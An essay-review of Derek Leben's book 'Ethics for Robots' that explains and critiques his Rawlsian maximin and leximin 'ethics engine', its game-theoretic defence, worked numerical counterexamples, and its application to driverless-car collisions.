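# Derek Leben's "Ethics for Robots": the case for a contractualist moral algorithm

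## Why does Leben think robots need an explicit moral theory?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose decisions meet moral standards. In his short book *Ethics for Robots: How to Design a Moral Algorithm* (2019), the philosopher Derek Leben wants a procedure that a programmer could write down, which takes the actions open to a machine and returns the right one. He defines a robot as any machine with a body that can carry out complex tasks, meaning tasks that involve weighing several options, without direct human intervention. Driverless cars and some missile systems fit this definition. He leaves aside whether such machines can bear responsibility or hold rights, and whether anyone ought to build them, though he suspects that full automation is a good idea in transport and a bad one in war.

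The first four chapters cover the psychology of moral judgment, the game theory of cooperation, and a comparison of moral theories, and end with the theory Leben prefers. He takes it from the political philosopher John Rawls and calls it Contractarianism. On this theory, right actions are those that self-interested people would accept if they didn't know who they were. (Many philosophers call this view contractualism and keep "contractarianism" for the views of Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier.) The other four chapters turn the theory into a design for a program, the "ethics engine", and apply it to cars, to medical and rescue machines, and to police and military robots. The program's central rule is maximin, which is to choose the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible.

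The book grew out of a journal article on driverless cars, *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Suppose pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car that cannot stop in time. If the car brakes, it will hit them, and if it swerves, it will hit a wall and probably kill its passenger. A utilitarian program would choose the option with fewer expected deaths. Leben offered a Rawlsian program instead, but he did not try to defend Rawls's philosophy as a whole, which was too large a task for an article, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) recounts. He attempts that defense in the book.

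### Written rules and trained judgment

Engineers can give a machine morals top-down, by writing the rules themselves, or bottom-up, by having the machine learn from feedback. The best-known top-down proposal is the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, it must obey orders, and it must protect itself, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Leben's first objection is that nobody can apply the law against harm without a definition of harm. It is unclear, for example, whether insulting someone, lying to them or walking across their land counts. The robot also needs a threshold for how likely an injury must be before it counts, because almost any action carries some risk and a robot without a threshold could do almost nothing.

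His other complaint matters more for the rest of the book. When every option harms someone, including doing nothing, a ban on harm rules them all out. Doctors and soldiers often face such cases. Both complaints are objections to rules that provide no measure of harm and no way to rank one harm against another, not to written rules in general. Leben's own proposal is a written rule that is supposed to provide both.

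Leben grants that bottom-up design has an impressive record. In the annual ImageNet competition, in which programs recognise objects in photographs, the winner's error rate fell from 28 percent in 2010 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 to 6 percent. He objects to training a machine on moral judgments in the same way because someone must first decide which judgments count as correct, and human judgments are a poor standard. In chapter 1 he cites a 2010 experiment by April Bleske-Rechek and her colleagues on the trolley problem, in which a runaway train heads for five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. When the one was a stranger, 77.4 percent of participants said they would pull the switch, compared with 51.8 percent for a cousin and 34.3 percent for a parent or sibling. A machine trained on these answers would learn to weigh lives by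 kinship. Leben sees the same problem in a 2017 proposal by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, whose learning program would derive the value of each person from attachments that build up through contact, stories and emotional responses. Two machines with different histories would then put different values on the same people.

The experiment shows that people are partial to their relatives, but not that this partiality is a mistake. Many people think that a parent who saves their own child first does nothing wrong, and calling the preference a bias already assumes a view about whose interests count. Leben can accept this, since it is close to his own point that whoever picks the training data has taken a moral position, knowingly or not.

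In the book's conclusion, Leben also objects to opaque systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through positions and scored them by a fixed method, so its engineers could trace any move back to the line of play behind it. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from expert games, and when it made a startling move in the second game, nobody could explain why. If a medical or police robot made a similarly unexplained decision, the public could not tell whether it was brilliant or a malfunction. Leben wants the ethics engine to resemble Deep Blue and accepts that this may make it less powerful. Writers in Scientific American similarly argued for explicit principles because a robot that applies them can cite them when asked to justify what it did.

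Developers of language models now do some of what Leben asked for. They still use human feedback to train models towards the kind of answers people prefer, but they also write down what they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company revised several times in 2025, contains rules and an order of priority among the instructions a model may receive. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic set a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise preferred good judgment to fixed procedures. So the complaint that engineers simply train a network on human behaviour is out of date, but the rest of it still applies. Neither company has adopted a formula for weighing one person's loss against another's, and nobody can trace an answer back through a trained network as Deep Blue's engineers could trace a move. Leben still insists that the choice of principle matters. In *In AI Fairness,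 Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, a notice of his 2025 book, Miller quotes him on the absurd pictures that followed when Google adjusted its image generator for race and gender. Leben blamed the choice of fairness corrections rather than their use, saying the companies had "used the wrong ones".

### What morality is for

Leben wants to choose among moral rules without relying on his own feelings, so he asks what moral judgment is for. He compares it to a cash register. Nobody can tell from the wiring or software which of two registers is better without knowing that registers exist to add up prices and handle money. His answer, which he traces to Darwin, is that moral judgments arose through natural or cultural selection because they made self-interested creatures cooperate. The idea is common in the field. In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, the computer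 scientist Kuipers also starts from the idea that humans need morality to get along in one society, and when Leben informally polled an audience of moral psychologists in 2017, only one person disagreed.

He gives cooperation a narrow meaning. Two friends who both like skydiving, and like it best together, will jump together out of plain self-interest, and they need no morality to do it. A cooperation problem is a situation in which each party's self-interested choice leads to a result that all of them like less than another available one. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both work alone and both lose their harvests. Leben models this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two prisoners whom the police tempt to inform on each other.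 He names the players Ethan and Sean. Each can cooperate or defect, and each ranks the outcomes from 3 (exploiting the other) through 2 (both cooperate) and 1 (both defect) to 0 (being exploited). Ethan's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Sean cooperates | Sean defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethan cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ethan defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Sean cooperates, Ethan gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Sean defects, Ethan gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Ethan therefore does better by defecting whatever Sean does. Sean can reason in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own move. Yet each would get 2 if both cooperated. Switching to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse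 off, and it would be universal because everyone gains. The Stag Hunt is a milder case. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and anyone who settles for a hare gets 1. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who goes after the stag, but both may still settle for hares because neither can be sure what the other will do.

When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for computer programs that played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The winner, Tit-for-Tat, was one of the simplest. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds with Leben's payoffs, two Tit-for-Tat players collect 20 points each, while two players who always defect, a strategy called Hawk, collect 10 each. Hawk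 beats Tit-for-Tat by 12 to 9 when they meet, because it gets 3 points to Tit-for-Tat's 0 in the first round and both get 1 in each later round. Tit-for-Tat never outscores its partner in a match, but it won the tournament because it did well with every partner that would cooperate. Its weakness is that one accidental defection makes two Tit-for-Tat players take turns punishing each other from then on, so each averages 1.5 points a round instead of 2.

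Leben concludes that strategies in this family are optimal in cooperation problems, and cites a review of a 2004 competition in which 73 of 223 entries built on Tit-for-Tat. "Optimal" is too strong, because how well a strategy does depends on the other players. Among players who always cooperate, for example, Hawk earns 3 a round while Tit-for-Tat earns 2.

His argument from game to morality follows a method from the study of birds. In the 1970s John Krebs and his colleagues worked out how a great tit should forage if it is to get the most food for the least energy. They then varied the size of the prey and the effort of catching it, and found that the birds behaved much as the equations predicted. The best explanation is that the behaviour evolved to solve that problem. Leben does the same with Tit-for-Tat and two rules that he finds in ordinary moral judgment, where battery means intentional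 and harmful physical contact without consent:

| Ordinary moral rule | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|
| You may not commit battery on someone who has not done so to you. | If the other player cooperated, cooperate. |
| You may commit battery on someone who has done so to you. | If the other player defected, defect. |

Leben argues that such a close match would be very unlikely if cooperation problems had played no part in the history of moral judgment. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, and it is much weaker than the one about the birds. Krebs's equations could have failed in the laboratory, whereas this comparison rests entirely on two short conditionals that Leben himself put into matching form. The match is also inexact. The second moral rule permits retaliation, but Tit-for-Tat always retaliates. People also condemn an attack by one stranger on another, whereas Tit-for-Tat responds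 only to what the player itself has suffered. The likeness is some evidence that reciprocity helped to shape judgments about violence, but little evidence about the rest of morality, such as the duty to help someone who can never return the favour.

### Does the origin of morality settle what is right?

Even if the history is correct, it does not follow that people ought to do whatever serves the purpose moral judgment evolved for. A taste for sugar presumably evolved because it led human ancestors to food, but nobody takes that as a reason to eat more sugar.

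Leben replies in chapter 3 that all values are instrumental, so any "ought" depends on a goal. An engineer who warns against building a bridge of glass is objectively right, but only relative to the goal of a bridge that stands. A doctor who recommends antibiotics assumes that the patient wants to recover. Everyone shares these goals, so nobody states them. He thinks moral claims work the same way, with cooperation as the unstated goal. Immanuel Kant held instead that moral commands are categorical, meaning that they bind people whatever they want. Leben objects that anyone who sincerely believes they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it, and that a command which ignored everything they care about could not provide any. He concludes that moral commands cannot be categorical.

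Even if this argument works, it shows only that moral claims serve some goal. A utilitarian could accept every step and name the relief of suffering as the goal. This objection is weaker for a designer of robots than for a moral philosopher, because a robot has no goals until somebody gives it some. A manufacturer who wants a machine that people with conflicting interests can all live with has already chosen Leben's goal of cooperation. Leben makes a similar concession when he says that readers who doubt the link between ethics and cooperation may take the book to be about "cooperation for robots".

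Leben does not think he needs the retreat, because he is a moral realist, someone who holds that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. He treats strategies as abstract objects. The Queen's Gambit exists as a chess opening whether or not anybody plays it or profits from it, and a rule can be the best one for cooperation problems even if nobody has discovered it. The hard case for this view is Gyges, the man in Plato's *Republic* who finds a ring that makes him invisible and can rob and kill without punishment. Leben models him with an Exploitation Game, which keeps the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but lets one player, the master, force the other, the slave, to always cooperate. The master then gets 3 in every round and the slave gets 0. Leben concedes that the master has no practical reason to stop, but holds that he still does wrong because he is playing Hawk,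 which is by definition uncooperative.

This concession is hard to reconcile with two other parts of the book. Leben defines a cooperation problem as one with an alternative that everyone would prefer, but the Exploitation Game has none, since moving to mutual cooperation would raise the slave's payoff from 0 to 2 and lower the master's from 3 to 2. He counts it as a cooperation game because the payoffs are essentially unchanged, but the players' available moves have changed, and so has the result of self-interest. His argument against Kant also assumes that nobody can sincerely believe they ought to do something and not care, yet he says Gyges can hear that morality requires him to free his slaves and answer "I don't care" without contradiction. Perhaps Gyges only reports what the rules of morality require, as a person can know the rules of chess without wanting to play. But then those rules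 apply to him whatever he wants, which is a good part of what Kant meant by "categorical". In practice, a company or an army that could safely exploit others would have, on Leben's account, no reason of its own to install an ethics engine.

Someone who accepts the goal of cooperation still has to decide what to program, and Leben gives two reasons not to use Tit-for-Tat itself. First, systems that work by trial and error tend to settle on whatever is good enough. In simulations that Peter Danielson described in 1992, programs playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas formed tribes of cooperators and defectors, with wars between the tribes and the occasional criminal. Second, Tit-for-Tat gives no answer in a case like that of the car, where cooperating with one person means defecting on another. The passenger and the pedestrians may never have defected on anyone, and the car cannot spare them all.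 Leben wants a more general rule that reduces to something like Tit-for-Tat where mutual benefit is possible and still selects an action where it is not. He looks for this rule among existing moral theories.

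## How does Leben compare moral theories, and why does he choose maximin?

In chapter 3, Leben compares the theories he teaches in introductory ethics courses. Utilitarians hold that the right action produces the most happiness, net of suffering, for everyone it affects. Natural rights libertarians hold that an action is wrong when it infringes someone's rights without their consent, for instance by damaging their body or property, and that nobody has a duty to help. For Kantians, an action is wrong if it could not consistently become a rule for everyone. In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character would do.

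All four theories condemn murder, but they disagree about a case Peter Singer described in 1972, in which a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will get muddy clothes. Leben puts the rescuer's loss at 260 units, for ruined shoes and a few days' annoyance. He puts the child's death at 4.1 million, using the payment the US government makes to the families of dead soldiers and the value insurers set on a year of life. A libertarian may walk past, but on these figures a utilitarian should wade in unless the child is more than 99.994 percent likely to survive without help.

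### A test for moral theories

Leben wants an outside check for deciding which moral theory to program, like the experiments scientists use to choose between theories, because consistency and agreement with intuition are not enough. He invents "tacotilitarianism", on which an action is right if it increases the number of tacos in the universe, as an example of a theory that is consistent but that nobody would accept. Intuition doesn't settle the choice because each serious theory fits most intuitions but conflicts with them in some cases.

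Leben finds a standard for comparing moral theories by treating them as rationalizations. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with two forms of contraception. People condemned it, offered reasons that the story had already ruled out, and kept their verdict when they ran out of reasons. Leben concludes that moral theories are attempts to systematize intuitive judgments. If those judgments exist to produce cooperation, then theories can also be judged by how well they produce it. This explanation fits some theories better than others. Joshua Greene, another psychologist Leben draws on, applies it to theories of rights, and utilitarianism contradicts common intuitions so often that it would be a poor rationalization of them.

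A theory then has to meet three conditions. It must be consistent, with categories clear enough to measure. It must give a definite answer in a wide range of cases, including dilemmas. And in a cooperation problem it must select a universal Pareto improvement on the Nash equilibrium, an outcome that every player prefers to the one self-interest produces. The third condition does the most to decide between theories, but it applies only where such an outcome exists. When a car must hit either a pedestrian or a wall, no option is better for everybody, so the condition doesn't favor one rule over another. Success in cooperation problems may be a reason to trust a theory, but it cannot show that the theory gives the right answer in a collision.

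Utilitarianism recommends mutual cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoffs add up to 4 if both players cooperate, 3 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect. Leben then raises Sean's payoff for exploiting Ethan from 3 to 1,000. Each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation is still the only outcome that both prefer to mutual defection. But the total is now largest when Sean gets 1,000 and Ethan gets nothing, so a utilitarian must recommend exploitation. Leben calls this game the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma, after Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", although Parfit used the phrase in discussing a different problem, whether a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and happier one.

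The change requires the payoffs to measure amounts. In chapter 2 they were only rankings, which nobody can sensibly add up, and Leben admits in a note that the switch is "potentially objectionable". A utilitarian needs amounts anyway, and would object instead that Ethan loses only 1 unit compared with mutual defection, while Sean gains 999. If Sean could hand over even 10 units, both would be far better off than under mutual cooperation, but the game does not allow it. The case against utilitarianism depends on counting an outcome as a success only if everyone gains. That standard follows from Leben's account of what morality is for, so a reader who rejects the account has no reason to accept the result.

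Libertarianism passes in both versions, because the exploiter gains at the other player's expense, which Leben counts as a violation of rights. It fails in the Stag Hunt. A hunter who settles for a hare gets the same whatever the partner does, so he takes nothing from the partner and violates no right. Libertarianism therefore permits both hunters to settle for hares, whereas utilitarianism selects the stag because it gives the largest total. A libertarian might answer that the hunters can agree to hunt the stag, and that breaking the agreement would then violate a right, but Leben's games don't allow agreements. Still, he is right that libertarianism by itself only permits the better outcome, and a robot's designer needs a rule that selects it.

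Leben leaves Kantian ethics out of the final comparison, having already dismissed its categorical commands. It might have done well. If each player asks which move it would be best for everyone to make, only the outcomes in which both act alike matter, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection in all three games. This is a familiar reading of Kant, though looser than that of Leben, who looks for logical contradictions. He also sets virtue ethics aside because it makes no definite predictions. He describes a virtuous person as acting sometimes like a utilitarian and sometimes like a libertarian.

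### The original position

Chapter 4 presents Rawls's theory as the one that passes every test. Leben reasons that people cheat because their interests differ, so making them cooperate requires hiding whatever makes their interests differ and leaving what they share. Rawls does this with the original position, an imagined standpoint from which people choose principles without knowing which person they will be. A "veil of ignorance" hides their age, ethnicity, religion and plans. They still know general facts, such as that people need food and often work harder when they have incentives. Nobody in this position would agree to enslave all Norwegians, because they might turn out to be Norwegian. They are still as self-interested as before, but this now leads them to treat everyone equally.

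As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Rawls designed the device for choosing the principles of a society's basic structure, which includes its constitution, its economic system and the family. His parties make this choice once, and it is permanent. They rank equal basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and the difference principle third. The difference principle allows economic inequalities if they most benefit the least advantaged. Leben instead applies the device to single actions by single machines, and he takes only one rule from it, maximin.

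In Leben's version of contractualism, anything that has preferences can be a party to the contract, including young children and animals. They cannot sign a contract, but this one is hypothetical and depends on what they would choose if they could reason. Leben ranks human lives above animal lives using John Stuart Mill's argument that anyone who knew both would prefer the human one. Rivers and laptops have no preferences, so they matter only if others care about them. This boundary is less clear than he suggests, because he also writes that plants "prefer" sunlight to darkness, which would seem to make them parties too.

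Since the parties do not know their own tastes, they can compare outcomes only by primary goods, the things anyone needs whatever their aims. Leben lists life, health, opportunity and essential resources. Opportunity depends on a person's surroundings as well as their abilities, so locking someone in a room is the same kind of harm as paralysing them. Leben excludes secondary goods, such as televisions, religious observance and wealth beyond the essentials. Rawls's list, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers people's rights and freedoms, their opportunities and official powers, their income and wealth, and the social conditions that support their self-respect. Institutions distribute these goods, whereas the goods on Leben's list are closer to what a car or a surgical robot can destroy.

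The list also helps Leben with an old problem for utilitarians, who have to compare one person's happiness with another's. Suppose a rich person insists that a $200 pair of shoes makes them happier than $200 of lifesaving medicine would make a sick child's family. A utilitarian can only refuse to believe them. Leben can answer that the shoes are not a primary good, and that everyone values primary goods equally. But this claim of equal value is doubtful. Everyone needs health and freedom of movement, but that does not mean everyone gives them the same weight, and Leben accepts in chapter 5 that well-informed people trade security against liberty in different ways.

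### Harsanyi's objection

Rawls argues that people in the original position would choose maximin as the rule for distributing these goods, because any of them could turn out to be the person with the worst result. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, first published in 1975, the economist John Harsanyi (2014) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that Rawls has no viable alternative to utilitarianism.

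Leben illustrates the dispute with six people and two options. The first option gives everyone 10 units, and the second gives 120 to one person and nothing to the other five. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would get 10 units from the first option and an average of 20 from the second (a sixth of 120), so the second seems to be in their self-interest. Maximin selects the first option because its worst result is 10 rather than 0.

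Leben agrees with Harsanyi that a self-interested chooser should maximize expected value. He denies that this chooser can calculate it. Rawls's veil is "thick", and it hides how many people hold each place as well as which place is yours. You know that under the second option somebody gets 120 and somebody gets nothing, but the people with nothing could number five or five million. Without those numbers you cannot work out your chances, and Leben thinks that self-interest then tells you to play safe. (He lets numbers back in later, but only to break ties between equal losses.)

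The last step does not follow without further argument. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities, and maximin is one of them. The other three can all favour the gamble on Leben's numbers:

- The principle of insufficient reason gives every possibility the same weight. If the possibilities are just "120" and "nothing", the gamble is worth 60 and the equal split 10.
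- Minimax regret limits how much you could wish you had chosen differently. The gamble can cost you 10 in this sense, and the equal split 110.
- Hurwicz's criterion averages the best and worst results, with a weight that reflects the chooser's optimism. It favours the gamble once the best result has a weight of more than one twelfth.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thought maximin rational under three conditions: there is no secure basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious choice guarantees something acceptable, so that you care little about getting more, and the other choices could lead to something you could not accept. He later wrote that the first condition plays a minor role. The other two are plausible for someone who is choosing the institutions they will live under for life and can secure their basic liberties by choosing cautiously. Whether they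 hold for Leben's six people depends on what 10 units can provide. In a collision where every option may kill someone, the second condition fails because no choice guarantees an acceptable result.

Better decision theory may not settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces it to different moral ideals. Rawls's model leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances represent an impersonal ideal of adding up everyone's utility. Leben regards the veil as a tool for producing cooperation, so he can choose the thick veil because it leads to a better rule. Utilitarianism fails when the payoff for exploitation is 1,000, and maximin, he says, succeeds in every game. If that is true, he can defend maximin even if he loses the argument about probabilities.

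### Levels or changes?

Applying maximin requires deciding how to measure the "worst result". It could be the amount that a person ends up with, or the amount that they gain or lose. Leben measures each person's gain or loss from the prior state, which is what they have before the machine acts. In his example, six people have health scores on a scale from 0 to 100. One person starts at 90 and the other five each start at 5.

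| | Person 1 | Each of the other five | Worst result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior state | 90 | 5 | 5 | 115 |
| Option one, final level | 30 | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| Option two, final level | 99 | 10 | 10 | 149 |
| Option one, change | −60 | +25 | −60 | 65 |
| Option two, change | +9 | +5 | +5 | 34 |

If maximin compares final levels, it selects option one, where the lowest level is 30, over option two, where it is 10. If it compares changes from the starting amounts, it selects option two, where the smallest gain is 5, over option one, where somebody loses 60. The choice of measure therefore reverses Leben's verdict. (The book prints 140 for 149 and 16 for 34, but these errors do not change the ranking.) A utilitarian prefers option one by 31 units on either measure, because subtracting the same starting amounts from both options does not change the gap between them.

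Leben's reason is that it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the condition of others. He adds that the rule protects health and essential resources, not fortunes, so it gives the rich no defence against taxes. He also says he sees no way for a Rawlsian to dismiss the prior distribution, but Rawls's theory provides one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's parties care about the absolute level of their primary goods, and the veil of ignorance hides the present state of their society so that existing arrangements cannot bias the principles they choose.

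Reasoning from self-interest supports the same conclusion. If you might turn out to be any of the six, option one leaves you with 30 for certain, while option two may leave you with 10, and it would be little comfort that you used to have 5. Measuring by changes can have a harsher effect than in Leben's example. Suppose a machine must take either 30 units of health from someone who has 90 or 25 from someone who has 30. The second loss is the smaller change, so maximin spares the healthier person and leaves the other with 5.

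Measuring changes does match a common moral judgment. If option one means that a medical robot ruins one patient's health to help five others, most people would call it an assault, and Leben's rule forbids it. But this judgment is about what one may do to people, and it is closer to the libertarian's concern with rights than to anything in Rawls's original position.

### Does leximin always produce cooperation?

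Leben invites readers to check that maximin leads to cooperation in every game he has described, and it does. He goes further and claims that leximin, which is maximin with a tie-break, produces cooperation in any cooperation game at all. But his games are almost symmetrical, with the same payoffs for both players apart from the 1,000. The claim fails in a lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not in his book, where Sean is much better off than Ethan from the start:

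| | Sean cooperates | Sean defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethan cooperates** | 2, 11 | 0, 12 |
| **Ethan defects** | 5, 5 | 1, 10 |

Ethan and Sean get (2, 11) if both cooperate, (5, 5) if only Ethan defects, (0, 12) if only Sean defects and (1, 10) if both defect, with Ethan's payoff listed first. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer the result of mutual cooperation. This is a cooperation problem by Leben's definition, and mutual cooperation is the only universal Pareto improvement on mutual defection. Yet leximin selects (5, 5), in which Ethan exploits Sean, because its lowest payoff is higher than that of any other outcome. A follower of Rawls might welcome this as help for the poorer player, but leximin fails the test that Leben used to reject utilitarianism. Utilitarianism passes the test here because it selects mutual cooperation,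 which has the highest total payoff, 13.

Leben's proof, in a note to chapter 5, establishes less than he needs. Suppose outcome A is a Pareto improvement on outcome B. If you list each outcome's payoffs from lowest to highest, every payoff in A is at least as high as the corresponding payoff in B, and at least one is higher. Leximin compares the lists from the bottom and stops at the first difference, so it selects A. Its choices are therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available outcome would benefit someone without making anyone else worse off. But exploitation can be Pareto optimal too. In the table, (5, 5) is Pareto optimal because every other outcome is worse for Ethan. Utilitarian choices are also Pareto optimal, because any Pareto improvement raises the total, so the proof gives no reason to prefer leximin to utilitarianism.

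Leben can repair the claim by measuring each player's change in payoff from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then gives (+1, +1), exploitation by Ethan (+4, −5), exploitation by Sean (−1, +2) and mutual defection (0, 0). Mutual cooperation has the largest minimum change, +1, so leximin selects it. The repair also works in any game where some outcome is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium. Measured from that equilibrium, the better outcome's smallest change is above zero. Leximin must select an outcome whose smallest change is at least as large, so everyone gains.

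This requires measuring gains and losses from what people would get if they all defected, though. Leben measures them from what people have before the machine acts, which may differ. If Ethan and Sean both start with nothing, their changes are the same as their payoffs, and leximin again selects (5, 5). To guarantee cooperation, the program would first have to work out what would happen if everyone followed their own interest. Hobbes's social contract has a similar starting point, the condition people would be in without any agreement. Rawls, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, thought that this state of nature had no moral significance, and he devised the original position largely as an alternative to it.

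## How would the algorithm decide in practice?

Leben models the ethics engine on chess programs such as Deep Blue, with people in place of pieces. It works in five steps:

1. It records the people involved and the primary goods each has now, their prior state.
2. It lists the available actions and predicts what each would leave every person with.
3. It subtracts the prior state from each prediction, which gives a gain or loss per person.
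4. If there is time, it asks people whether these figures match what they want, and corrects them.
5. It chooses an action by leximin.

In his example, Ethan starts with 12 units and Sean with 34, and the machine has three options:

| | Final levels (Ethan, Sean) | Changes | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option one** | 3, 4 | −9, −30 | −30 |
| **Option two** | 33, 48 | +21, +14 | +14 |
| **Option three** | 28, 59 | +16, +25 | +16 |

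Option three wins because its smallest change, 16, is the highest of any option's. The book misprints the 16 as 14, which would tie options two and three, but option three would still win the tiebreak by 25 to 21. As in the earlier example with six people, comparing final levels instead of changes would reverse the result, because option two's lowest level is 33 and option three's is 28.

### Turning people into numbers

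The engine is allowed to record a person's age, sex, size, bodily functioning and location, because these affect how badly a crash or a disease would hurt them. It may not record race, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, occupation or class. Leben argues that judging individuals by the average of their group is bad statistics, and that treating a person as interchangeable with other members is disrespectful. The statistical argument applies equally to age, since a program that gives a 70-year-old a lower chance of survival also relies on a group average.

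Leben is also too optimistic in claiming that restricting the engine to physical facts would prevent discrimination. In chapter 8 he discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the program disproportionately rated black prisoners as high risks. Leben blames the program's use of demographic and economic data, and would allow only facts about the individual, such as past behaviour. But a criminal record partly reflects how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, so a program's estimates can depend indirectly on race or class even when its data include neither.

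The engine measures health by the probability of survival, estimated from records of similar cases. For opportunity, Leben suggests checking how often people with a given condition appear in a broad sample of ordinary activities, such as owning a home or having a career. He says that if blind people make up 0.01 percent of the population but 0.001 percent of the sample, blindness restricts opportunity by 10 percent. But they would then be appearing at a tenth of the expected rate, a shortfall of 90 percent.

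The engine must then compare losses of different kinds. Leben says there is no agreed exchange rate between health and opportunity, so he applies maximin within a single person, and the engine picks the action whose worst loss in any category is smallest. For example, a robot may slightly injure someone to free them from a kidnapper. But to rank the injury as the smaller loss, the robot must already have an exchange rate that puts injury and captivity on one scale.

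Consent is supposed to correct these default values. Without it, a robot shop assistant might refuse to sell cigarettes because a pack lowers the customer's chance of survival by 0.00004 percent. When there is time, the engine confirms the person's preference and checks that nobody is forcing them, that they are not a child, drunk or otherwise impaired, and that they know enough about the choice. The checks become stricter as the possible loss grows. A robot tattooist could tattoo a spider over a client's whole face, but only after cognitive tests, a waiting period and an online course.

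### Breaking ties

In his 2017 article, Leben broke ties by removing every copy of the tied worst value, a rule he now calls Maximin+. He dropped it because it can fail to choose a Pareto improvement. For example, (1, 2, 2) is a Pareto improvement on (1, 1, 2) because it is better for the second person and worse for nobody. Maximin+ removes all the 1s, leaving (2, 2) and (2), then removes all the 2s and picks at random because no values remain. Leximin removes a single 1 from each list, leaving (2, 2) and (1, 2), and selects the first because its lowest remaining value is higher.

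The new rule, Leximin, also gives a definite answer to the trolley problem. Suppose that a person who dies loses 99 units. If nothing is done, the one person gets 0 and the other five get −99 each. If the switch is pulled, the one gets −99 and the five get 0 each. The worst value is −99 either way. Maximin+ removes every −99, which leaves only zeros, so it picks at random. Leximin removes only one −99 from each option. Doing nothing still has a −99 left and pulling the switch does not, so Leximin sacrifices the one to save the five. The number of people harmed matters only when the losses are equal, a restriction that critics have attacked.

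The code printed in the notes to chapter 5 would not reach this answer. It searches for the highest minimum starting from 0, so it finds no winner when every minimum is negative, as in any dilemma where all the options harm someone. Changing the starting value would not be enough, because the code also marks rejected actions with −1 and then ignores every action whose minimum is −1 or lower. A working version would need a marker that could not also be the value of a real loss.

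When a decision has several stages, Leben applies leximin to whole paths. A chess program will accept a bad position on the way to a good one, but the ethics engine avoids paths that pass through a disaster. In his example, the worst-off person's results along one path are 5, −33 and 15, and along another they are 4, 7 and 5. The engine takes the second path, because its lowest value is 4, even though the first ends better. (The book names a different path as the winner, but its lowest value is −1.)

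### Collisions

A driverless car following Leben's design estimates each person's risk of harm on each path it could take. The estimate depends on the speed and angle of impact, how well protected the person is, and their age and size. In his example, the car hits a cyclist on one path, with a risk of 80 for the cyclist and 10 for the passenger. A utilitarian car adds the risks, a car following Leben's rule uses the highest, and a selfish car counts only its passenger's. The table adds a second path, not in the book, on which the car hits a wall, with a risk of 85 for the passenger and none for the cyclist.

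| | Hit the cyclist | Hit the wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 90 | 85 | wall |
| **Leben's rule** | 80 | 85 | cyclist |
| **Selfish** | 10 | 85 | cyclist |

Leben predicts that utilitarian cars would have fewer collisions in total but that cars using his algorithm might have fewer fatal ones, and he suggests testing this in simulations with millions of interactions. His prediction about fatal collisions is doubtful. He measures harm by the probability of death, and the sum of everyone's probabilities of death is the expected number of deaths, which the utilitarian car minimises in each decision. Philosophical Disquisitions works through a case in which braking lowers four pedestrians' chances of survival from 99 to 5 percent, and swerving lowers the passenger's from 99 to 1 percent. Leben's algorithm brakes because the worst-off person then has a 5 percent chance of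 survival instead of 1 percent. Braking results in about 3.8 expected deaths, compared with about 1 for swerving.

Leben rejects the use of social information, so he condemns the Moral Machine, an online MIT game in which players decide whether a car should kill, for example, a homeless person or an executive. He thinks it measures prejudice rather than moral judgment. He is less firm about whether the algorithm should consider how many years a person has left to live. In a note, he considers multiplying each person's chance of survival by their expected years of healthy life, so that a 50 percent chance of 30 years counts as 15 and an 80 percent chance of 5 years counts as 4. He thinks people in the original position could accept this, but he hesitates because it comes close to ranking people by social value.

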